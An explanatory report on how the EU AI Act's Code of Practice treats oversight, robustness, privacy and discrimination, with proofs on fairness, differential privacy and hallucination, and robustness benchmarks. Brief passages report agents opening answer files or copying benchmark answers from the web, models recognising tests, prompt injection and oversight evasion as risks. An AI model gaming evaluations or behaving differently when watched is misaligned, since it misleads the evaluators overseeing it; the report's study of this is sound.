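- **Cyber offence**: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
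- **Harmful manipulation**: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The provider must decide which other risks are systemic. To do this, it lists the risks that could stem from its model, using the five types and their examples, and examines the nature and sources of each.

### Where the four principles appear

| Principle | Example of a type of risk | Listed source | Specified risk |
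|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | None by name | Capability to evade oversight; level of oversight, as an affordance | Part of loss of control |
| Robustness | None by name | Hallucination and unreliable performance, as propensities; removable guardrails, as an affordance | None |
| Privacy | Privacy and the protection of personal data | None by name | None |
| Non-discrimination | Non-discrimination | Discriminatory bias, as a propensity | None |

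Of the four principles, human oversight has the strongest position in the Code, where the concern is models that evade or resist the people in charge. In Article 14 of the Act, most of the dangers come from the overseers, who may trust the system too much or know too little about it. A caseworker who approves two hundred recommendations an hour without reading them would be a problem under Article 14, but this would hardly count as a loss of control under the Code, because people could still switch the model off.

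Robustness appears only among the sources of risk. The provider must consider hallucination when it examines how another harm could arise, such as a major accident caused by false instructions, but the Code does not list false answers as a systemic risk in themselves. This is reasonable for a classification of large-scale harm, but it means a very unreliable model may pass if its errors are small and scattered.

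Privacy is the opposite case, a type of harm with no specific source in the Code's list. The list includes neither memorisation nor the presence of personal data in the training material. The nearest entries are general ones, such as capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights. None of the Code's 37 sources is a flaw in the data, whereas data-related sources form the largest cluster in Schnitzer and colleagues' list. The Code describes what a finished model can do, tends to do and has access to, so it would cover biased data under the propensity they produce. It has no such entry for memorised addresses, so a provider that relied on the list would have to identify that risk itself.

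### How discrimination left the compulsory list

Discrimination had a stronger position in the Code of Practice at first. The Code's drafts came out on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Version | Discrimination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Compulsory, if large-scale and illegal | Suggested as a further risk |
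| Second draft, December 2024 | Compulsory, if large-scale and illegal | Providers must consider it |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | Providers must consider it | Providers must consider it |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gives two examples of large-scale, illegal discrimination. Many organisations might use a model in high-stakes automated decisions, or developers might build applications on it that carry its discriminatory patterns into many systems. The draft excludes deliberate misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression.

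Three months later the third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration", together with privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The compulsory list kept only the four risks that are on it today. Politicians who had negotiated the Act protested, and civil society groups objected in dozens of pages of submissions. The dispute was mainly about the first condition of Article 3(65).

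### Whether the risk must be specific to advanced models

The wording of the article supports the drafters. It requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the words about reach and fundamental rights explain why a risk's impact is significant without replacing that requirement. A model does not need frontier capabilities to prefer male applicants, and small, old models have done so too. In their statement on the final chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs call the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to assess systemic risks.

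The Act's negotiators replied that they had never agreed to this. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, wrote to the Commission's vice-president for technology on behalf of the Parliament's negotiating team and the Spanish Council presidency. They argued that the drafters had confused which models the rules cover with which risks providers must assess. In their view, a model's capabilities help decide whether it is covered, but the provider of any covered model must assess all systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights. They also argued that a voluntary code may not narrow what the legislature enacted.

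The letter quotes the part of Article 3(65) that mentions fundamental rights but omits the disputed condition about high-impact capabilities. It was also written a year after the Parliament's vote, so it is weaker evidence of what the legislators intended than the text they adopted. However, Article 51 gives the negotiators a better argument, because the Commission may designate a model for its impact even if it lacks the most advanced capabilities. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Its developer says its training stayed below the threshold, but the Commission could still designate it because it has many users. On the strictest reading of Article 3(65), the provider of such a model might then have no systemic risk to assess, and the power to designate it would serve little purpose.

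The classification depends heavily on whether "specific" means "found only in" or "arising from". *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the European office of the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, offers evidence for the second kind of link. It cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. A risk that grows with scale plausibly arises from it, but the finding does not show that smaller models are free of the prejudice. In the final Code, growth with capabilities is only a contributing characteristic, so this evidence alone would not be enough to classify the risk as systemic.

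The drafters' own list does not clearly fit the strict meaning, though. Weaker models can also write manipulative messages, yet harmful manipulation is one of the risks that providers must assess. The drafters can answer that only advanced models manipulate whole populations well, but CDT could make a similar argument about covert prejudice in models that thousands of employers use.

Recital 110 supports the negotiators' view of what kinds of harm can be systemic. It names discrimination and privacy. It doesn't use the word "manipulation", although it mentions disinformation and threats to democracy. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that the legislators took the recital almost entirely from the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers. One of them, Caroli, worked on the Act as a parliamentary adviser, so the account is well informed. This borrowing explains the recital's cautious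 phrase about paying attention to risks, since organisations "commit to devote attention" to them in the Hiroshima code.

Read together, the article and the recital support the view that rights risks can be systemic and that a provider has to consider them, but that a particular risk must still meet all three conditions to count as systemic.

### Whether others can deal with it better

The drafters' other argument concerns who can act. A model that ranks applicants unfairly harms nobody until an employer uses the ranking, and the employer's instructions, data and legal duties all affect the result. According to CDT, the third draft described the optional risks as "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT went through those laws and found gaps in each:

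- Most of the AI Act's rules on fundamental rights apply only to high-risk systems. Even then, the system's provider has to manage only those risks that it can reduce through the design of the system or through technical information, which may not include a bias in the underlying model.
- The General Data Protection Regulation applies to a model if it contains personal data, but authorities decide this case by case.
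- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act covers only designated "gatekeeper" companies and requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

This account of the law's gaps is convincing, but it does not establish how many people are harmed because of them. CDT also observed that the third draft did not require providers to tell downstream firms how they had looked for bias in the training data. The firms expected to deal with the problem would have lacked some of the information they needed.

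The drafters' own earlier work weakens the argument from downstream use. They chose the risks for the second draft partly by whether a model provider could meaningfully assess them, and they included discrimination. Article 3(65) does not exempt risks whose harm occurs downstream, and it requires that the risk can spread along the value chain. Cyber offence stayed on the list even though a cyberattack also depends on what someone else does with the model.

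The 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other groups wrote in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) that risks to fundamental rights are linked to a model's pre-training, set-up and fine-tuning, and so arise in the model as well as in the systems that firms build on it. They also rejected the defence that the draft made compliance easy by following safety frameworks that companies already used. Meta's and Google's frameworks, they noted, left out bias and discrimination, so a Code based on existing practice would have left them out too.

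The drafters are right that a model provider cannot fully assess discrimination risk alone. It can test whether swapping a name changes the model's assessment of a CV, but not whether a particular employer has a lawful justification for its selection criteria. This is a reason to divide the work between provider and deployer, but not to excuse the provider from its share.

### Remote hazards and everyday failures

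Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, objected to the list for a different reason. Its *EU AI Act* (2024), a comment on the first draft, warned that companies would neglect risks with better recent evidence behind them. Its March 2025 *EU AI Act* comments on the third draft repeated the objection, described loss of control as close to science fiction and called for a focus on more immediate concerns. A developer can count how often a deployed model gives wrong or biased answers, but proving that it has been diligent about a catastrophe that has never happened is much harder, particularly for a small developer.

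CDT (2024) had made a similar criticism in its comments on the first draft, asking the drafters to weigh probability and severity openly. It also wanted them to drop the qualifiers "large-scale" and "illegal" from the entry on discrimination. Article 3(65) provides a basis for "large-scale", since it requires a significant impact and spread at scale, but not for "illegal", since it refers to negative effects on fundamental rights without limiting them to unlawful acts.

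The definition covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, so a harm need not have happened yet. The Act also defines risk by severity as well as probability, so everyday failures do not take priority over rare, severe ones. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of enabling an attack that harms ten million people, and also causes 10,000 unjust job rejections a year. The expected number of people harmed is 10,000 a year in both cases. An auditor can count the rejections, but the one-in-a-thousand figure is an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

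Hugging Face's argument about evidence is therefore good, but its legal argument is weaker. Its remark about science fiction is also less convincing than it was in early 2025, because models now work as agents for long periods with little supervision. However, the article does not rank weapons or cyberattacks above discrimination, and recital 110 lists them together. The drafters made four risks compulsory because they judged them severe and urgent, a choice the Act permits but does not require.

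### What the final text requires

The final Code no longer labels any of these risks optional. Providers "will draw upon" the examples when they compile their list of risks, so a signatory cannot simply leave out discrimination or privacy. It can still conclude that neither is a systemic risk in its case.

Suppose thousands of firms use a provider's new model, and the provider finds that the model rates applicants lower if their names suggest a foreign origin. The provider would list discrimination as a possible risk, and bias is a recognised source of risk. Because so many firms use the model, the effect may be significant and may spread. But if the provider's older, weaker models show the same bias, it could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and assess it no further. That argument would be harder to make if only the new model could infer applicants' origins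 from their writing style and rated them lower as a result.

A provider's decision about whether discrimination is a systemic risk also affects which risks its model must be evaluated for, because the Code ties model evaluations, including those by outside experts, to the systemic risks that the provider has identified. Providers must always treat the four specified risks as systemic. They must also define measurable risk tiers for these four, based on capabilities, while for discrimination they may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, may disagree with a provider's conclusion.

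## Mathematical results on conflicts between the principles

Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that some of the goals behind robustness, privacy and non-discrimination conflict with each other, and that different goals within non-discrimination can also conflict. Taxonomies list the principles side by side, which does not show that satisfying one can make it harder to satisfy another. None of the results below concerns human oversight.

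A proof covers every system that meets its conditions, which no test can do, but it shows only that a conflict exists under those conditions. The size of the conflict in a given product depends on quantities that must be measured.

### Two kinds of equal treatment

Journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why, using an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classification:

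FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of a group that really has the property in question, such as reoffending.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who really have it.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the property whom the system fails to flag.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the property whom the system flags anyway.

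The identity follows from counting. The system correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the share of people wrongly flagged by the share without the property, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. There are two groups of 1,000 applicants, and 50% of the first group and 20% of the second would default. In both groups, 80% of the applicants the model flags would default (a positive predictive value of 0.8), and the model fails to flag 20% of those who would default (a false negative rate of 0.2).

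| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Applicants who would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Flagged applicants are equally likely to default in both groups, and the bank misses the same share of defaulters in each. Yet a creditworthy applicant from group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. The bank can close this gap only by making one of the other two measures unequal. For example, if it wrongly flagged 10% of creditworthy applicants in each group and still caught 80% of defaulters, 89% of flagged applicants in group A would default, but only 67% in group B.

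Many systems give probabilities instead of flags. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions for such scores. First, scores should be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the predicted property. Second, people with the property should have the same average score in both groups. Third, people without the property should also have the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

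Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If people with the property score y on average and people without it score x, then p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which means that p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). If two groups have different base rates, calibrated scores therefore cannot have the same x and y in both groups, unless prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1). This holds however the scores are produced, so a bank that replaced its model with loan officers would face the same conflict.

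The conflict is small when the groups' base rates are close. With base rates of 21% and 20%, the bank's false positive rates would be 5.3% and 5%. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal PPV and FNR, the false positive rate for black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. These base rates come from recorded reoffending. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and the identity cannot separate that part from differences in behaviour.

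The mathematical results also do not determine which measure to use. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing by use: equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a doctor interprets. In its simulation of 20,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%, a lower threshold for the second group brought both false positive rates to about 27%, but two people with the same score may then get different decisions.

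Equal false positive rates can also be a poor sign of equal welfare, a point that *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes about defendants. In the bank's case, if 500 more creditworthy people from group A applied and the model flagged none of them, the group's false positive rate would fall from 20% to 10%, but the model would still wrongly flag the same 100 people.

These results apply to a general-purpose model when a company uses it to classify people, but not when the model drafts a letter, because a letter has no true or false class.

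### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation outputs. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

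A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. The term δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, often around one in a million. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely with a person's record as without it. If a model trained without Anna's record had a 1% chance of producing her address, a model trained with it would have at most a 2.7% chance.

The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000. The guarantee also applies to each record, and one person may appear in several records. If Anna's address appears in ten training documents and each counts as one record, then ε = 1 per document amounts to ε = 10 for her.

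### Why small groups lose more accuracy

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy changes one step of ordinary training. For each example, training computes a gradient, the adjustment to the model's parameters that would reduce the error on that example. Private training shortens any gradient above a set length ("clipping") to limit each example's influence, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients.

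Both changes affect rare groups more. A model fits unusual examples poorly, so their gradients are large and clipping shortens them more. The noise is the same size for every group, so it distorts a small group's contribution more. Similarly, adding noise of about 10 to a published count causes an error of about 0.1% if the count is 10,000, but about 10% if it is 100.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed the effect on images of handwritten digits. They cut the number of eights from 5,851 to 500 and kept about 6,000 images of each of the other digits, so a typical batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97% of eights and 99% of twos. With it, at ε = 6.23, the model recognised 98% of twos but only 77% of eights. With clipping alone or noise alone, it recognised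 93% of eights, so most of the drop came from combining the two.

The same pattern appeared for tweets in African-American English, darker-skinned faces and rare species. Group size was not the only factor, though, because the private model still recognised reptiles well after training on few pictures of them. Showing the model a rare group's examples more often, which is the usual remedy, can't be combined directly with private training because repeating an example breaks the limit on its influence.

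These experiments show that one training method tends to hurt minorities, but they don't prove that privacy must always do so. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) provides some theory for small networks and traces the unequal harm to clipping, unbalanced data, and differences in how strongly each group's distinguishing features show up in the data. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) examines methods that replace real records with artificial ones. Privacy had no visible effect on one simple method, but it clearly disadvantaged minorities when the method modelled each group separately.

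Developers can reduce the disparate impact of differentially private training. Experiments in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) did not confirm an earlier suggestion that this impact arises mainly when developers reuse settings from non-private training. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, found a fault in methods that adjust the clipping length during training. Once the model fits the majority well, most gradients become short, the permitted length shrinks with them, and the minority's gradients lose nearly all their influence.

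In a simple example, 60% of the data points lie near 0 and 40% near 1, so the mean is 0.4, but the method's estimate moves to 0. Zhao and colleagues set a minimum clipping length. On two small image datasets, this made accuracy for the worst-served class over 10 percentage points higher than with the faulty method, and 5 points higher than with a fixed clipping length. It is not known whether a large language model would gain as much.

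### When learning requires memorising

More careful clipping may not remove the conflict entirely. Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that, under certain conditions, a model must memorise some examples to be as accurate as possible.

Feldman's model treats data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of different species seen from different angles. A few are common and very many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. That one example may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/n, which will probably appear again and is worth learning, or it may be an outlier that will never recur. A learner cannot tell which from one example, so it has to fit both kinds to do well on the first.

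Feldman measures memorisation as the chance that a model labels an example correctly after training on it, minus the chance after training only on the other data. Differential privacy limits this difference. If there are ten possible labels and the other data give no clue to the right one, a model trained without the example will be right about 10% of the time, and at ε = 1 a model trained with it can be right at most about 27% of the time. A patient with a rare form of a disease may therefore get a worse prediction from a model that protects patients' records.

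The accuracy lost by not fitting rare examples depends on how the frequencies of the subpopulations are distributed. In Feldman's numerical example, there are 50,000 subpopulations and as many training examples, and the frequency of each subpopulation is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and a learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable, which is about 15% for ten classes. The loss is negligible if few subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. A provider can also reduce the loss by collecting more examples of rare cases, so that the model no longer depends on any single one, though that means collecting more people's data.

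The theorem concerns labels, such as "bird" or "benign", not whole texts. A model could memorise that a scan shows a rare tumour without being able to reproduce the patient's name. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) extends the argument to irrelevant details, but only for specially constructed tasks. Neither result proves that a chatbot has to store home addresses. Only extraction experiments can establish what a particular model has stored.

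### Why models hallucinate

Rare facts also explain some hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that a model's error rate when producing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model can learn to recognize correct spelling because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a stranger's birthday is missing from the training data, the model has no basis for preferring the true date to the 364 false ones.

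For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the hallucination rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. This reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's estimator, which uses the share of observations seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. Capital cities appear often in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong.

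The result rests on several assumptions:

- The training data contain no errors. Real data do, which would tend to raise the rate.
- The facts follow no pattern, so nothing else in the data helps to predict them.
- The model is calibrated in a weak sense: the statements to which it gives a high probability make up about the same share of its own output as of the training text.

Calibration is the assumption most likely to fail in a finished product. It is reasonable for a base model, which has only learned to predict the next word, but later training can make a model less calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, therefore states that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that used a list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

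Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models still guess when unsure because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model that is 25% sure of an answer gains a quarter of a point on average by guessing. If a wrong answer lost three points, the same guess would lose two points on average, and guessing would raise the average score only above 75% confidence. Of ten widely used tests, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

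They also had four models answer 4,326 factual questions twice each, abstaining when the two answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, and its correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this method despite the drop in errors. The experiment shows the incentive to guess rather than abstain, but not how much of the hallucination in today's products it causes.

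*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a seemingly more pessimistic proof, by Xu and colleagues, that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. The proof counts any answer other than the correct one as a hallucination, even an honest "I don't know", so it limits what a model can know more than how honest it can be.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. In their setting, a model that produces statements absent from its training data generally cannot, and more data alone does not help. They assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This excludes reasoning, since a model that has learned to add can correctly answer a sum it has never seen. Where the assumption holds, as with birthdays, a model that must answer can avoid hallucinating only by repeating what it has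 read. This protects accuracy but compromises privacy when the repeated text contains personal data. A model that may decline to answer can avoid both problems.

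## Performance and stress tests of robustness

Proofs can establish that some errors are unavoidable, but only tests measure how often a model or system makes them. A performance test measures how well the model or system does a task under normal conditions. A stress test changes those conditions, for example by rewording a question or making a tool fail, and measures how much worse the results get. Both can only sample a chatbot's possible replies, as Patro and colleagues pointed out.

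### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and treats the three separately. Accuracy is how often the output is correct, and the provider must declare it in the instructions for use. Robustness is resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity is resilience to outsiders who try to change what the system does by exploiting its weaknesses.

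Suppose a benefits office checks applications with a system that is about 95% accurate on ordinary forms. If accuracy falls to 80% when applicants write dates in an unusual format, the system has a robustness problem. It has a cybersecurity problem if a dishonest applicant can trick it into approving a claim. The article sets no numerical threshold for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity.

Evaluators use five main test designs, and each leaves a different question open.

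| Test | What the evaluators do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Ask each question once and compare the reply with an answer key | Whether the questions were in the training data |
| Rewording | Ask the same questions in different words | Whether a rewording changed the meaning |
| Unfamiliar data | Use material unlike the training data, such as recent events | How unfamiliar it is, if the developer keeps the training data secret |
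| Repeated runs | Give the system the same task several times | Whether a consistent answer is also correct |
| Deliberate manipulation | Try to make the system break its rules | What a more skilled or patient attacker could do |

### The same question in different words

The simplest measure of robustness is the drop in accuracy between original and altered inputs. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered 90% of 300 easy science questions correctly, but only 84% after another model had reworded them. A provider could report this result as a drop of 6 percentage points, as 93% of accuracy retained (0.84 divided by 0.90), or as a 60% rise in errors (from 10% of the questions to 16%), so an assessor should check which figure the provider is quoting.

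The drop also understates the instability. The model lost 18 correct answers on balance, but it might have lost 40 and gained 22. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) therefore counts the questions for which at least one of five rewordings makes a correct answer wrong. If each rewording had an independent 6% chance of doing so, 27% of the questions would fail this stricter test.

A rewording that changes the meaning would make a model look less robust than it is. *Hallucination-R1* used only rewordings that kept the meaning, and those that led to wrong answers were about as long and as grammatically complex as those that didn't. However, its analysis used a model even smaller than Qwen2.5-7B. According to *RoParQ* (2025), larger models are generally more consistent across rewordings, but gaps remain.

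*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that rewording benchmark questions changed the accuracy of 34 models but left their ranking largely the same. A buyer who relied on the original questions would probably still pick a good model, but might underestimate its error rate. On older benchmarks, more models tended to do better with the original wording, possibly because they had memorised the questions, but this trend was not statistically significant.

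### The same task five times

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these designs. The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as agents, meaning systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. The tasks were 165 general assistant jobs, such as finding information on the web, and 26 of the 50 cases in an airline customer-service benchmark. The team left out the other 24 cases because they contained errors.

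Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team then reworded the instructions, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the format of the data. It measured robustness as accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before, capped at 1.

The team measured consistency across repeated runs as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and one that succeeds four times scores 0.36. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because the formula does not measure correctness. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports scores between 0.55 and 0.87 for the 15 agents, averaged over the tasks.

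When tools broke, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy. Rewording lowered accuracy more, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Because these scores measure the share of accuracy an agent keeps, a weak agent can still score high. The agent with the best overall robustness score, 0.99, solved only about half of its tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of progress brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability, which they define as a combination of consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. The reliability gains can look larger when measured by how far agents fall short of a perfect score. The least reliable agent scored 0.69 and the most reliable 0.87, so the best agent's shortfall is less than half the worst agent's. A firmer finding is that even recent agents often cannot tell which of their own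 answers are wrong, and that on the assistant tasks some newer models were worse at this than older ones.

The team also found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers to the assistant tasks, and that many went straight to copies of the answers on the web. It closed these loopholes before publishing its final results. Without such an audit, a high score may partly reflect an agent's ability to find the answers.

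### How often current models hallucinate

Hallucination rates depend on how often a model declines to answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions, in November 2025. At launch, even the best models gave only slightly more correct answers than wrong ones. In the latest results, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

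That 4% is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. A model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, declines 48 and gets two wrong has a hallucination rate of 4%. A model that answers 79 correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 21 has a rate of 100%, although it is right far more often. The tiny model LFM3-1.7B ranks third, at 8%, because it declines most of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, but it may still answer few questions correctly.

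A newer model may also guess more. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its score, which subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones, is slightly lower than that of Mythos 5. Whether this is an improvement depends on the use. A pharmacist, for example, would probably prefer the model that declines more often.

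### What journalists found in news answers

Benchmarks with short factual answers don't detect faults such as missing sources or misleading context. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test for these faults and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about the news, in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added editorial comment.

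The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. The 45% figure therefore includes answers that had no significant accuracy problem. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other assistants ranged from 30% to 37%.

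The results also roughly indicate how assistants handle unfamiliar material. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had significant issues, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries were hosting the 2026 football World Cup. News about the trade war was changing quickly, while the number of World Cup hosts was settled. But the trade war question also required more interpretation, so novelty may explain only part of the gap.

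Journalists can spot misleading context that an automated grader would miss, which is the main strength of this design. But the broadcasters have an interest in how assistants use their work, and they asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few ordinary users would do. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often a typical news answer is wrong.

The assistants had improved since the BBC's first study, published in February 2025. In the BBC's part of the research, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, although the second round switched to the free versions. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU still relied on the 2025 figures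 at an event in July 2026. Those figures describe assistants that are now more than a year old.

### Errors in long tasks

Small error rates add up when an agent works through many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete a 50-step task only about 60% of the time. Real agents can often notice and correct their errors, so tests have to measure whole tasks.

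A coding benchmark from Snorkel AI has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints, at which the agent has to extend its earlier code. In his notes on the benchmark, Gabe Orlanski distinguishes between passing a checkpoint's core tests and passing all of its tests. A third, strict measure also takes earlier checkpoints into account.

| Requirement | GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort |
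|---|---|---|
| Core tests | 69% | 74% |
| All tests at the checkpoint | 32% | 30% |
| Strict measure | 16% | 14% |

A provider could truthfully describe Opus 5.5 as succeeding at 74% or at 14% of the checkpoints. The 14% figure is more relevant to a company that wants the agent to work on its code unsupervised for days, while the 74% figure may be enough if a programmer reviews every stage.

Results on professional work are similar. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed between 41% and 48% of long tasks in corporate law, investment banking and consulting on a single attempt. Over four attempts, it solved 246 of 480 tasks (51%) at least once. It therefore solved some tasks on one attempt and failed them on another, and a client who sees only one attempt cannot know whether it succeeded.

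### Resistance to deliberate manipulation

Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their robustness scores, so a system with a perfect score may still be easy to manipulate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as particularly difficult to defend against because the hostile text comes from sources that neither the user nor the developer controls. The report also concludes that no combination of methods yet ensures the high reliability that critical uses require.

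Evaluators usually report the share of attacks that succeed, but that figure means little without the number of attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Attackers can also learn from their failures, which a fixed set of test attacks does not capture.

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test from real use, so good behaviour in any kind of stress test may not carry over. They add that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability are still few and follow no common standard.

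### When different models make the same mistake

ALLAI warned that many products built on one model could share its faults. Using several models would remove this danger if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

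Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies. Models are therefore likely to share more of their remaining errors as they improve.

Using several models as a safeguard is less effective when they make the same errors. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

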